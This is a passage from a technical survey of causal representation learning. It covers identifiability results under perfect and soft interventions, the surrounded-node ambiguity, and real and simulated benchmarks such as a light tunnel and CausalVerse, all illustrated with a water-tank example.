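where E1 and E2 are independent standard Gaussians. The measurements are X1 = −2·Z1 + 2·Z2 and X2 = 2·Z1 − Z2. An experimenter collects normal data and data in which Z2 has variance ¼, but never intervenes on the effect Z1. Substituting the equation for Z1 gives X1 = −2·E1 + 4·Z2 and X2 = 2·E1 − 3·Z2. A model with no arrow, whose independent variables are E1 and Z2, therefore fits both datasets exactly. The measurements have variances 20 and 13 in the first dataset and 8 and 6.25 in the second, whichever model we use. The tank has the same problem if people only ever turn the valve. Without a hose week, the unexplained part of the level serves as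 well as the level itself.

These results require at least as many measurements as latent variables, a condition that a camera with a million pixels easily meets. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the linear theorem to systems with more latent variables than measurements. One perfect intervention per variable is still sufficient if the noise is non-Gaussian, because the learner can then use features of the data beyond its covariances, which are not enough on their own.

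In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues used the *support* of the latent variables, the set of values they can take, and assumed almost nothing about their probabilities. Their mixing function is a polynomial, and their interventions hold a variable at one exact value (a do-intervention). If the learner's decoder is a polynomial of the same degree as the true mixing function, the learned variables must be linear in the true ones. A quadratic relation would double the degree of the decoder's output. Now suppose a worker holds the level, V2, at exactly 1 for a week, and the learner looks for a variable that also stays constant that week. The mixture V2 + c·V1 changes whenever the valve, V1, does, unless c = 0. The learner therefore recovers the level up to its unit and zero point.

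The theorem makes no assumption about the causal graph, which may contain loops, so it covers the tank with a float that shuts the valve. It doesn't require an experiment either, since the learner could select the frames of an ordinary recording in which the level happened to be at 1. For general smooth mixing functions, Ahuja and colleagues proved only an approximate result, which requires many do-interventions on each variable.

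Buchholz and colleagues instead allow any smooth mixing function but require a linear Gaussian causal model. The log-ratio between two datasets is then a quadratic function of the latent variables. An image of the tank with the valve at 1 and the level at 2 has a log-ratio of 0.5 for the valve week and −1.5 for the hose week. If we knew the distributions, we could get the valve opening of 1 from the first number, then solve ½·v1² − v1·v2 = −1.5 to get the level of 2. The learner doesn't know the distributions, but Buchholz and colleagues proved that one perfect intervention per variable determines everything up to order and linear scale. They also found that do-interventions are not sufficient here. A week with the level held at 1 shows only a small subset of the possible images, and when the mixing can be any smooth function, those images put little constraint on the rest.

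The Gaussian assumption also narrows the ambiguity. If litres are a curved function of height, the two can't both be Gaussian, so the learner must choose whichever one is. If neither is Gaussian, the theorem no longer applies, and the learner's choice of scale doesn't reflect any property of the tank.

| Result | Causal model | Mixing function | Data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
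| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | any smooth | any smooth | normal, plus one perfect intervention per variable; genericity | order, possibly curved scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | any smooth | any smooth | two perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | order, possibly curved scale |
| Varıcı and colleagues, general | any smooth | any smooth | normal, plus two perfect interventions per variable, in unknown pairs | order, possibly curved scale |
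| Varıcı and colleagues, linear mixing | any smooth | linear | normal, plus one perfect intervention per variable | order, linear scale |
| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear | normal, plus one perfect intervention per variable | order, linear scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | linear Gaussian | any smooth | normal, plus one perfect intervention per variable | order, linear scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | any, including loops | polynomial | normal, plus one do-intervention per variable | order, linear scale, zero point |

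All of these results assume that the mixing function is invertible, and all require interventions on every variable to recover every variable.

### Before-and-after pictures and video

In the datasets so far, no picture from the hose week is linked to a particular picture from the normal week. Brehmer and colleagues studied linked pairs, which show the system before and after a perfect intervention on one unknown variable, with the noise acting on all the other variables unchanged. Suppose a tank's valve is at 1 and its level is at 2, so U2 = 1. If the hose sets the level to −1, the valve is still at 1 in the second picture. If the operator instead closes the valve to 0, the level falls to 1, because U2 hasn't changed.

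Brehmer and colleagues proved that such pairs determine the variables and the graph up to CRL equivalence, for any smooth causal model and mixing function. The proof requires some pairs for every variable and some with no intervention, but only one kind of perfect intervention per variable and no genericity condition. Pairs from different interventions can almost always be told apart, because a hose pair leaves the valve unchanged and a valve pair leaves the noise in the level unchanged. Any two models that fit the data must therefore sort the pairs into the same groups. Within the hose group, the new level is independent of everything in the first picture, so the percentile lemma shows that one learned variable depends on the level alone.

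Such pairs are hard to obtain because the water in a real tank keeps moving between two photographs, which changes U2. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call such data counterfactual because it shows what would have happened under the same noise. Yao and colleagues object to the term because both pictures show things that actually happened, and they think the assumption can be weaker than that of an intervention. They have a point for a tank on a calm day and two photographs taken a moment apart. But the level takes time to respond to the valve, so a second photograph taken too early won't show the effect, and by the time a later one is taken, the noise will have changed.

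Video relaxes the requirement. CITRIS, a method that Phillip Lippe and colleagues published in 2022, uses image sequences in which an action may change the behaviour of some variables at each step, while the others follow their usual dynamics and can still change between frames. In Yao and colleagues' account, methods of this kind can separate the variables an action changed from those it left alone, provided no variable affects another within a single time step. If different actions isolate each variable in turn, the learner recovers each one individually. The tank would have to be filmed fast enough that the valve's opening in one frame affects the level only in later frames. With one photograph a day, the level would respond to the valve within a single time step, and the condition would fail. CITRIS also requires information about which variables each action targeted, which the results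 for separate datasets don't require.

### What stays the same

Yao and colleagues argue that these methods all rest on one *invariance principle*. In each kind of data, some property of a group of variables stays the same while other things change, and the learner looks for a representation with a part that shares this invariance. In before-and-after pairs, the values of those variables stay the same. Across environments, the distribution of every variable not downstream of the intervention stays the same, or some of the slopes that make up the score do. In video, the probability of the next state given the last stays the same.

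The main theorem of Yao and colleagues requires the learned part to retain all the information about the unchanging variables and to show the same invariance. The learned part then identifies those variables as a block, which means it recovers the group as a whole but may mix the variables within it. If each variable forms its own block, the variables are recovered up to order and scale. Yao and colleagues list 30 published results as special cases, though they note that proofs based on nonlinear ICA with auxiliary variables don't fit directly.

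Recovery also depends heavily on the assumption that the invariance breaks as soon as the learned part includes any other variable. This is plausible for pairs, since in a hose pair the valve keeps its value and anything that involves the level changes, but it can easily fail for distributions. Suppose the hose sets the level to N(0,1). In normal running, V2 − ½·V1 equals ½·V1 + U2, which has variance 1.25. In the hose week, valve and level are independent, so the variance is 1 + ¼, which is also 1.25. Both this mixture and the valve keep the same distribution across the two weeks, so a learner that looked only for an unchanging distribution could return either one. The theorems for particular settings avoid this by using more of the data, including the valve week.

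An experiment by Yao and colleagues supports their view that the invariance need not come from a real intervention. They simulated a chain of three variables, Z1 → Z2 → Z3, and replaced Z2 with fresh random values while still computing Z3 from the old ones. No physical action could produce this change, which they call a "nintervention", because Z3 depends on a value that is no longer there. A network trained to keep the distribution of two learned variables constant still recovered Z1 and Z3 as a block. The block explained 86% of the variance of Z1 and 87% of the variance of Z3, but only 7% of the variance of Z2.

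Yao and colleagues stress that learning the causal graph, meaning which variables cause which, still takes causal assumptions, either real interventions or a restricted form for the mechanisms. A representation can therefore pass every test of invariance without determining what an action would do, which an impact measure has to predict.

### What an acting agent could record

A robot that films the room it works in and logs its own commands collects data most like the data for CITRIS. The robot doesn't know in advance that command 3 changes the water level, but if each command changes one variable, the command's number can serve as the variable's name. Von Kügelgen and colleagues similarly note that, in their setting, one may use the name V3 for whatever the third intervention changed. Naming becomes difficult when one command changes several things at once, such as an arm movement that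 fills the tank and splashes the floor.

The robot could also produce the paired datasets that the general theorem requires. Running the same pump with two different settings gives two interventions on one variable, and the robot knows that both act on the same variable without knowing what the variable is. But it has to choose the settings at random. If it adds water whenever it sees that the valve is closed, the level depends on the valve again, and the intervention is no longer perfect. An agent working on a task usually acts on what it sees, so its ordinary data contain mostly soft interventions, and it would need separate periods of deliberate experiment to produce perfect ones.

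Even random commands may not produce perfect interventions. Varıcı and colleagues give the example of a robotic arm filmed by a camera with the whole arm in view, where the joint angles are the causal variables. The robot can set a joint to a random angle, but the angles it can reach may depend on the positions of the other joints, which makes the intervention soft. Brehmer and colleagues regard the need for perfect interventions as arguably the largest gap between their assumptions and many real systems.

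Coverage is a harder problem for a measure of side effects. Brehmer and colleagues point out that in many systems nobody can intervene on every variable, sometimes because it would be unsafe. In the room with the vase, the variables the penalty should protect are the ones we least want the robot to experiment with. The robot can learn its own joints, the pump and the valve by moving them thousands of times, but it can't repeatedly break the vase to find out which part of its representation stands for the vase.

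Intervening on only some of the variables can still identify those variables. Varıcı and colleagues proved that two perfect interventions on a single variable identify it, even without interventions on the others, and Ahuja and colleagues have a similar result for do-interventions under polynomial mixing. The other variables are generally not identifiable, but Yao and colleagues found that the learner can recover them as a block if they are independent of the identified variables and the representation retains everything in the image. The condition of the vase may well be independent of the water level as long as the robot avoids the vase, but if the vase never breaks during training, its condition doesn't vary and the learner can't recover it. Recordings of other people's accidents could supply the variation, as could a simulator whose images come from the same mixing function as the robot's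 camera.

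## Ambiguities left by weaker interventions

Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, give two reasons why perfect interventions on single hidden variables are hard to arrange. First, experimenters who don't yet know what the hidden variables are can't easily choose an action that changes only one of them. Psychological treatments, for example, tend to affect several mental variables together. Second, even if experimenters find such an action, they may be unable to stop the variable's causes from acting on it. Soft interventions, which change a variable without cutting off the influence of its causes, are easier to arrange. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* cites RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity, as a common example in genetics.

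### The surrounded-node ambiguity

With only soft interventions, a learner can find the valve and the arrow and still get the level wrong. Suppose it keeps W1 = V1 for the valve but replaces the level with

W2 = V2 + c·V1

where c is a fixed number other than −1. Its mixing function, g(w1, w2) = f(w1, w2 − c·w1), subtracts the extra term before producing the image, so the images stay the same. Adding c·V1 to both sides of the level's equation gives the equation for W2:

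| Week | Level in the true model | Level in the substitute model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | V2 = V1 + U2 | W2 = (1 + c)·W1 + U2 |
| Operator changes the valve's distribution | V2 = V1 + U2 | W2 = (1 + c)·W1 + U2 |
| Half-blocked pipe | V2 = 0.5·V1 + U2 | W2 = (0.5 + c)·W1 + U2 |
| Hose sets the level to a random value H | V2 = H | W2 = c·W1 + H |

A soft intervention on either variable still looks like a soft intervention on that variable alone. The operator changing the valve affects only the distribution of W1, and somebody half-blocking the pipe affects only the equation for W2. Setting c = −1 would remove the arrow in normal operation and bring back the noise model, but every other value leaves the graph unchanged.

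As before, the hose forces c = 0, but only if the learner knows the intervention was perfect. Otherwise it can treat the hose week as one more soft intervention and keep its value of c. A learner that wrongly took the half-blocked pipe for a perfect intervention would choose c = −0.5, because that makes W2 independent of the valve that week, and would report V2 − 0.5·V1 as the level.

Making the intervention almost perfect doesn't help either. If the pipe is nearly closed, so that V2 = 0.001·V1 + U2, the substitute's equation becomes W2 = (0.001 + c)·W1 + U2, which is an ordinary soft intervention for almost any c. Jin and Syrgkanis stress that the ambiguity remains however close a soft intervention comes to a perfect one. The error can also be large. With c = 100, the learned "level" is almost a second reading of the valve.

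The general definition, which Varıcı and colleagues first proposed in 2023, depends only on the graph. A parent i *surrounds* a variable j if i is also a parent of every child of j:

i ∈ pa(j) and ch(j) ⊆ ch(i)

Here pa(j) is the set of j's parents and ch(j) is the set of its children. A learner recovers a model up to the *surrounded-node ambiguity* if it gets the graph right, apart from the order of the variables, and each learned variable is a function of the matching true variable and the parents that surround it. The function can be nonlinear, so V2 + V1³ would also be an acceptable learned variable for the level, but the full map between the true and learned variables must be smooth and invertible.

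The level has no children, so the second condition holds automatically and the valve surrounds it. Likewise, any variable without children can mix with all its parents. A variable without parents, such as the valve, cannot mix with any other variable.

A child can protect its parent from this mixing. Let a float in the tank drive a pointer on the wall, with V3 = b·V2 + U3, where b depends on the pulley. The valve is not a parent of the pointer, so it no longer surrounds the level. If the learner still uses W2 for the level, the pointer's equation becomes

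V3 = b·W2 − b·c·W1 + U3

which contains an arrow from valve to pointer that the true graph lacks. The learner could remove the arrow by adding b·c·V1 to its pointer variable. But if a worker changes the pulley from b = 1 to b = 2, the correction would have to change from c·V1 to 2c·V1, and the learner must use the same variables in every environment. It can only keep the true graph by setting c = 0. The pointer, now at the end of the chain, can still mix with the level.

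### Environments in which everything changes

Jin and Syrgkanis's main theorem allows each environment to change every mechanism at once, instead of requiring interventions on single variables, provided the graph stays the same. It assumes that the causal model and the mixing are linear and that there are at least as many environments as latent variables. The noise terms must be independent, at most one can be Gaussian, and no two can have the same distribution, so the tank would need different noise. Under these conditions, the learner recovers the graph exactly and the variables up to the surrounded-node ambiguity.

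The strengths of the arrows must also vary enough. A variable with two parents has two strengths in each environment. If we plot each pair as a point in a plane, the points must not all lie on one line. With more parents, they must not all lie on one plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. This condition rules out the extra arrow from valve to pointer. With that arrow, the pointer's two strengths are b and −b·c, which always change in proportion, so the points lie on a line and the learner rejects the model. Jin and Syrgkanis call the assumption mild because strengths drawn at random from continuous distributions satisfy it with probability one. It is less safe for machines. For example, if one amplifier drove the pointer from sensors on both the valve and the tank, turning up the gain would change both strengths in proportion.

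Their algorithm first runs linear ICA in each environment, which recovers the noise terms as weighted sums of the measurements. In the tank, the valve's noise is a multiple of V1 in every environment. The level's noise is V2 − V1 in normal running and V2 − 0.5·V1 with the half-blocked pipe. Together, these two sums span the plane of all combinations of V1 and V2, and the extra dimension shows that the level has one parent. But nothing singles out V2 within the plane, so the algorithm can return any combination that isn't just the valve. With a pointer and a changing pulley, the pointer's noise spans a second plane, made of combinations of V2 and V3. The two planes share only multiples of V2, so the learner finds the level.

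Jin and Syrgkanis proved that for every model and set of environments that meet the theorem's conditions, another model also meets them, fits the data perfectly, and mixes each variable with all the parents that surround it. No algorithm can therefore remove the ambiguity, even if every environment is a soft intervention on one variable. In their simulations, which included 100 random models with five variables each, the algorithm recovered about 80% of the graphs exactly. The learned variables were usually accurate when no parent surrounded them. Those with a surrounding parent were typically much less accurate, and many had almost nothing in common with the variables they stood for.

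Getting this far with soft interventions on one variable at a time takes many interventions. A variable with p parents needs about p of them, in addition to data from normal operation. With fewer, a graph with one arrow missing can fit equally well. In the worst case, where every pair of variables has an arrow, the total for d variables grows as d². Ten variables would need about 45 interventions, compared with ten environments in which everything changes. An uncontrolled environment that changes enough can therefore be more informative than a careful experiment on one variable.

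*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) also proves that the variables can be recovered up to the surrounded-node ambiguity from at least d environments. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that the graph, and the variables up to order and scale, can be recovered from about log d environments with unknown interventions on several variables at once. Such a small number is plausible because ten environments can give each of 1,024 variables a different pattern of changes. The logarithmic rate is the best possible, since that many interventions can be necessary even when the variables are observed and the targets are known. But soft interventions don't generally allow recovery up to scale, so the theorem's assumptions must exclude substitutes like W2.

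### Curved mixing functions

Camera images depend nonlinearly on the causal variables, so they need a theorem that covers nonlinear mixing. Jin and Syrgkanis prove one for any smooth causal model and mixing function. It leaves the same ambiguity, which they again prove unavoidable. The theorem requires several sufficiently different soft interventions on each variable, and the learner must know which environments changed the same variable. "Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing" points out that this knowledge is a strong assumption, because for interventions on single variables, knowing which ones share a target is the same as knowing all the targets, apart from the order of the variables.

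The April 2026 revision of *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* requires no such information. Interventions can be soft, their targets can be unknown, and several variables can change at once. But the theorem restricts the causal model. Each variable must be a smooth function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, although the spread of the noise may depend on the parents. Faithfulness must hold, and the mechanisms must change in enough independent ways between environments. These conditions exclude systems whose mechanisms are linear in every environment, including the tank in its original form.

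The proof uses derivatives of the log-density. Mixed second derivatives show which pairs of variables remain dependent once all the others are known, but they are symmetric, so third derivatives are needed to show direction. In the curved tank that illustrated Welch and colleagues' method, the second derivative with respect to the level is constant, so the third derivatives involving the level twice are zero. This shows that the level has no children, so its neighbours must be its parents. The learner can then set the level aside and repeat the search among the remaining variables.

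The theorem requires at least

3n + 3E + T − 2S + 1

environments. Here n is the number of latent variables, S is the number without children, and E and T count the linked pairs and triangles in the undirected network of dependences. The tank has n = 2, E = 1, T = 0 and S = 1, so it needs eight environments. Ten variables with an arrow between every pair would need 284, far more than the ten of the linear theorem. Deliberately arranging that many would be impractical, though a long recording under drifting conditions might contain them.

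The learner recovers the full graph, and each variable mixes at most with the parents that surround it. Under an earlier theorem by Zhang and colleagues (2024), the learner needs fewer environments, six for the tank, but recovers only the undirected network. If rain also falls into the tank, valve and rain become dependent once the level is known, so that network links all three variables. Each learned variable could then mix all three. Under the newer theorem, the learner recovers valve and rain individually, and only the level remains mixed. The published version also claimed to improve on Jin and Syrgkanis's ambiguity, but the revision withdraws that claim because the definition presented as finer turned out to be equivalent to theirs.

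### Separating groups of variables

Sometimes a learner can recover variables from the data only in blocks, as in Yao and colleagues' theorem. A group of variables is *block identifiable* if, in every model that fits perfectly, the matching learned variables are an invertible function of that group alone. A learner that returned V2 + V3 and V2 − V3 would have recovered the level and the pointer as a block. Each learned variable mixes the level with the pointer, but not with the valve.

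In *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, Li, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) let the user choose which variables must be kept apart. In one of their examples, about epilepsy, sleep affects how well a drug works, the drug affects seizures, and all three affect the brain recordings. Researchers who want to generate realistic recordings under different drugs need to separate the drug from sleep, but may not mind if the drug and seizures stay mixed.

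Their algorithm takes the causal graph and the intervention targets as known and draws a *causal disentanglement map*. The map has true variables on one side and learned variables on the other, with an arrow wherever a learned variable might depend on a true one. The algorithm starts with every possible arrow, removes each one it can prove unnecessary, and stops when a full pass removes none.

Most removals come from comparing two datasets, as we can see with the valve, level and pointer. Suppose we have data from normal running and from two other pulley settings. Changing the pulley alters only the pointer's mechanism, so the log-ratio r between a pulley dataset and the normal one depends only on level and pointer. In the learned model, likewise, r depends only on W2 and W3. If we vary the valve while holding the true level and pointer fixed, r must stay the same, which gives

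0 = (∂r/∂w2)·(∂w2/∂v1) + (∂r/∂w3)·(∂w3/∂v1)

The second pulley setting gives another equation in the two unknowns, which are the valve's effects on W2 and W3. If the two equations are independent, both effects are zero, so the learned level and pointer don't contain the valve. They can still be mixtures of each other, and the learned valve could still contain all three variables.

In a hose week, the valve is independent of the level and the pointer, so the learned valve must be independent of them too and can depend only on the true valve. Comparing the hose week with normal running removes the pointer from the learned level, as before. The learner has now recovered the valve without any intervention on it, but the learned pointer is still mixed with the level.

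Li and colleagues also allow hidden common causes, such as income affecting both sleep and choice of drug, which most of the other theorems exclude. They proved that every separation the map shows is valid, but the map may miss others that are possible. The larger limitation is that the map requires the causal graph in advance. An engineer could draw the graph for a tank and use the map to plan experiments, but a robot in an unfamiliar room would have no graph to start from.

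Leaving variables untouched creates more ambiguity when the learner has only one intervention per targeted variable. Varıcı and colleagues found that, with linear mixing, even a perfect intervention then leaves a variable mixed with its parents unless the learner has already recovered those parents. The hose makes the level independent of the valve, but the learner can't test for that independence until it knows which combination of pixels is the valve. The problem goes away if every ancestor of a target is also a target. For example, an experimenter who changes the valve and the level but never the pointer can fully recover the valve and the level.

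### Knowing only what comes before what

The data may also leave some of the causal graph's arrows undetermined. Varıcı and colleagues assume linear mixing, one soft intervention per variable, and additional data collected without intervention. They recover each variable up to mixing with its parents, but only the *ancestry* of the graph, meaning which variables affect which others directly or indirectly. Their theorem holds for almost any causal model. Squires and colleagues had already shown that no better result is possible for linear causal models, but their own guarantee left variables mixed with all their ancestors.

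The learner knows from ancestry alone that the valve affects the pointer, but not whether it does so only through the level. If the pulley is changed only once, a model with an extra arrow from the valve directly to the pointer fits as well as the true one.

A soft intervention on a strongly nonlinear mechanism changes the score differently at different points, so one intervention can provide as much information as several. If the changes vary enough to separate the effects of all the parents, Varıcı and colleagues recover the full graph, and only the surrounded-node ambiguity remains in the variables. In linear Gaussian models, the score changes span at most two independent directions, which is too few for a variable with several parents.

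For the system valve → level → pointer, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Guarantee | Learned valve may contain | Learned level may contain | Learned pointer may contain | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL equivalence | valve | level | pointer | full |
| Surrounded-node ambiguity (Jin and Syrgkanis) | valve | level | pointer, level | full |
| Mixing with parents (Varıcı and colleagues) | valve | level, valve | pointer, level | ancestry only |
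| Mixing with ancestors (Squires and colleagues) | valve | level, valve | pointer, level, valve | ancestry only |
| Block from two new pulley settings (Li and colleagues) | all three | level, pointer | level, pointer | known in advance |

A learner can even recover a causal graph without recovering its variables. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, do this using only which measurements are independent of each other in each dataset. They need at most one perfect intervention per hidden variable and don't assume the learner knows how many there are. The learner gets the graph but can't read the variables' values from an image, and it may not be able to tell which way some arrows point. In the tank example, it can't tell whether the valve controls the level or the reverse. The two become independent only under the intervention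 on the level, which is the effect. A learner that doesn't know which variable each intervention targeted would see the same pattern if the level controlled the valve.

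## How well the variables are recovered in practice

Identifiability theorems assume unlimited data, a correct model and a training process that finds the best fit. In practice, the number of images is limited, the model is at best roughly right, and training may settle on a poor solution. Collecting more images helps only with the first of these problems.

### Scoring a recovery

To check a learned representation, researchers need the true values of the hidden variables, so they use simulations or machines whose settings they control. The usual score is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). It pairs each true variable with one learned variable to get the highest total correlation, ignoring signs, and then averages the correlations. Reordering the learned variables, flipping their signs or rescaling them linearly therefore doesn't change the score. A version based on ranks is also unaffected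 by nonlinear rescaling, as long as it is monotonic. A perfect recovery scores 1. Another common score, R², is the share of a true variable's variance that the representation can predict. For the causal graph, the *structural Hamming distance* counts the arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to get the true graph, so lower is better.

These scores can be generous. Suppose a learner recovers the tank's valve V1 perfectly and offers one of the following as the water level V2:

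| Learned "level" | MCC | Graph errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10·V2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| V2 + V1 | 0.97 | 0 |
| V2 + 100·V1 | 0.86 | 0 |
| V2 − V1 (the noise term) | 0.85 | 1 |

The third candidate still scores 0.86 because the valve half of the average is perfect and the valve is itself correlated with the level.

### The light tunnel

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three methods on a light tunnel, a real machine consisting of a long chamber in which a camera views a lamp through two polarising filters. A computer sets the five hidden variables that the methods have to recover: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs, and the angles of the two filters. Sensors also measure the filter angles, the current drawn by the lamp, and the light at several points.

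Pixel brightness is roughly proportional to LED brightness, except in the overexposed centre of the picture. The filters dim the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ1 − θ2) plus a small constant, where θ1 and θ2 are their angles, so very little light gets through when the filters are at right angles. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filters' frames form a halo that reveals each angle separately. Different inputs therefore produce different images, and a network trained on the correct answers could predict all five inputs from new images.

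Unlike most simulated images, these images contain noise. The lamp switches on and off 2,000 times a second, the camera and sensors add errors, and the filter angles change the strength of the noise. To see how much the noise matters, Gamella and colleagues also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel and ran each method on data from both the tunnel and the simulator.

The first method tested was the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, which trains a network to tell apart images from different environments. It was trained on 60,000 images, 10,000 from normal running and 10,000 from an intervention on each of the five inputs. On simulated images it averaged an MCC of 0.891 and 2.0 graph errors. On real images the MCC fell to 0.285 and the graph errors rose to 7.6, in a graph with only ten pairs of variables. Five training runs on the same real images produced very different graphs.

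Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the mixing. The method has to detect interventions on the hidden variables, and noise may make them too hard to detect. This is plausible because the implementation assumes noise-free mixing, and noise is the main difference between the two datasets. Gradually adding noise to the simulated images would test this more directly. Even the score of 0.891 doesn't establish that the method separated the inputs, because mixtures of them can score about as well, as they do in the tank.

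The second method compares several kinds of measurement, or views, of the same event and tries to recover the inputs they share. It recovered the three LED settings from the camera images together with the light and current readings. It failed to recover either filter angle from the images and the matching angle sensor, even though the sensor reading is almost a copy of the angle. The part of the network that processed the sensor reading had learned to output the angle, but the part that processed the images had not. A supervised network with the same architecture could recover the angles from the images, so the images contained the information and the architecture was able to extract it. Gamella and colleagues tentatively suggest that the halo is a difficult cue to find without labels.

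The third method, CITRIS, is for image sequences. Gamella and colleagues measured how well the learned variables assigned to each true input could predict it. The average R² was 0.092 on real data and 0.120 on simulated data, when it should be near 1. The highest R² between an input and the variables assigned to a different input was above 0.6 on both, when it should be near 0. Noise can't be the main explanation, because CITRIS did about as badly without it. Gamella and colleagues could not find the cause, though CITRIS trains several components together, and a failure in one could spread to the rest.

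The experimenters used the original code for each method, consulted the creators of the first two and searched widely for good training settings. But they tested only one method from each family and favoured methods with available code. The causal relationships among the inputs were also artificial. Turning up the red LED does not physically change the green one, so the experimenters wrote a structural causal model and had a computer draw the input values from it. The test therefore examines the assumptions about mixing, but not whether natural causes fit the models in the theorems.

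Two later papers use the real tunnel for easier problems. *CDFM* (2026) recovers causal graphs among the tunnel's variables, and *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts the effect of the red LED on a light sensor. Both start from measured quantities instead of images, so neither tests whether hidden variables can be recovered.

### Simulated scenes

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark with realistic computer graphics. It has 24 scenes, including falling objects, robot arms and city traffic, with about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos. Most scenes have between 3 and about 100 causal variables, and the simulator records the true value of each one.

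On three scenes with still images, a network trained on the true values reached an average MCC of 0.99, while the four causal methods averaged between 0.26 and 0.58. Three of those four still had an average R² above 0.84, so their representations retained most of the information about the variables without separating the variables from one another. On two video scenes, the best of five methods had an MCC of 0.25.

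The scenes did not satisfy all the methods' assumptions. For example, the method with the best MCC on still images needs more environments than the four camera views it was given. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of one scene with enough views, the method's MCC clearly improved. In another test, wrong environment labels hurt its performance more than too few environments did. Sensor noise may be why the contrastive method failed in the light tunnel, and the simulator has none, so results on a real camera could be worse.

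Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, asked how much the training task matters. They kept a method's causal constraint the same and changed only what the network had to do with the images:

| Training task | MCC, images (7 variables) | MCC, video (57 variables) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the input | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pick the matching view or future frame from several candidates | 0.62 | 0.36 |
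| Fill in hidden parts of the input | 0.38 | 0.08 |

The choice of task alone changed the MCC by more than 0.2 in both settings. Identifiability theorems are little help in choosing a task, because they describe the best possible fit and not how a network reaches it. R² was again much higher than MCC, reaching 0.94 on images and 0.92 on video with the best task. An impact measure that treated each learned number as a separate variable would therefore count changes in mixtures of variables, even with the best of these representations.

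### How many environments and images are enough

*Beyond identifiability*, from March 2026, proves how fast the errors shrink with more data in a simple linear model:

X = B·Z and Z = Aᵀ·Z + ν

X is the list of measurements, Z the hidden variables, B the mixing matrix, A the matrix of arrow strengths and ν the independent noise in the hidden variables. The measurements themselves have no noise. Each intervention freezes some hidden variables at their average values, removing both the influence of their parents and their own noise. The learner doesn't know which ones are frozen.

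Freezing a variable removes the surrounded-node ambiguity for the same reason that holding the water level at one exact value did in Ahuja and colleagues' theorem.

Experimenters need fewer environments if they freeze several variables at once. With six variables and four environments, for example, they can freeze each variable in a different pair of environments. If the first variable is frozen in environments 1 and 2 and free in 3 and 4, every other variable is frozen in at least one of environments 3 and 4. The measurements from those two environments therefore share only the pattern of variation that the first variable produces. This gives the first variable's column of B, up to scale, and the same comparison works for the other five.

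The theorem requires that, for any two variables, each is frozen in some environment where the other is not. If each variable is frozen in a different half of the environments, four environments are enough for 6 variables and ten for 252. With this arrangement, the number of environments needed grows logarithmically with the number of variables.

The learner also needs normal data at two noise levels to find the arrows in the causal graph, and the variance of each variable's noise must change by a different factor between the two. In the tank, the valve's noise variance might double while the level's triples. The learner can then find the graph by comparing the two covariance matrices of the hidden variables.

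Suppose there are d variables, p measurements and n images in total, and at most r variables are free in any environment with an intervention. The typical error in a column of B is then at most of order

√(r·log(pn)/n)

and the learner recovers the whole graph with high probability if the weakest arrow is stronger than a constant times

√(d²·log(pn)/n)

Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many images. An earlier result for interventions on single variables had an error of order n^(−1/4), which would require sixteen times as many. The number of pixels matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm.

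With ten variables, a million pixels and a weakest arrow of strength 0.1, setting the second expression equal to 0.1 gives about 260,000 images. With twenty variables, it gives about 1.1 million. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so these figures show how the requirement grows but can't be used to set the sample size for an experiment. The images must also be independent draws, which excludes successive frames of a video.

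These bounds require the mixing to be linear and not close to losing one of the variables, and they don't cover noisy measurements. They are a first step towards a theory of estimation, but they can't be used to calculate how many images would have been enough in the light tunnel.

### What the scores miss

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that the usual scores are unsuitable when the true variables affect one another. In the tank, a perfect reading of the valve has an R² of 0.5 for the water level, even though it measures only the valve. If the level's noise variance fell from 1 to 0.01, the same reading would have an R² of 0.99.

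MCC has a similar fault. Suppose two learned variables are Z1 + 0.5·Z2 and Z2 + 0.5·Z1, where Z1 and Z2 have equal variances. If Z1 and Z2 are uncorrelated, the MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC is 0.99, although the mixing hasn't changed. Yao, Huang and colleagues wrote that such mixtures would score exactly 1, which overstates the problem. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) calculated that the score only approaches 1 as the true variables become almost perfectly correlated.

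A small test set can also inflate MCC, because the best match among many candidates looks good by chance. Joshi and colleagues found that a representation made of random noise scored 0.83 when there were only two samples for each learned variable. This effect is negligible with five variables and thousands of images, as in the light tunnel, but serious for a language model with thousands of internal dimensions and a few hundred test examples. MCC is still the most common choice. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 used it, and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses it on synthetic data.

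A correct graph is also weak evidence that the variables were recovered. Yao, Huang and colleagues generated 100 random systems of three variables and replaced the first variable with a mixture of the first and second. A standard algorithm still found the correct graph in 77% of cases.

Their alternative is a score called T-MEX, short for test-based measurement exclusivity. It is based on testing, for each learned variable and each true variable, whether the two are still related once all the other true variables are known. A learned level of 10·V2 is completely determined by V2, so the valve adds no information about it, whereas a learned level of V2 + V1 still varies with the valve when V2 is known. The correlation between valve and level no longer causes confusion, because the test holds the true level fixed.

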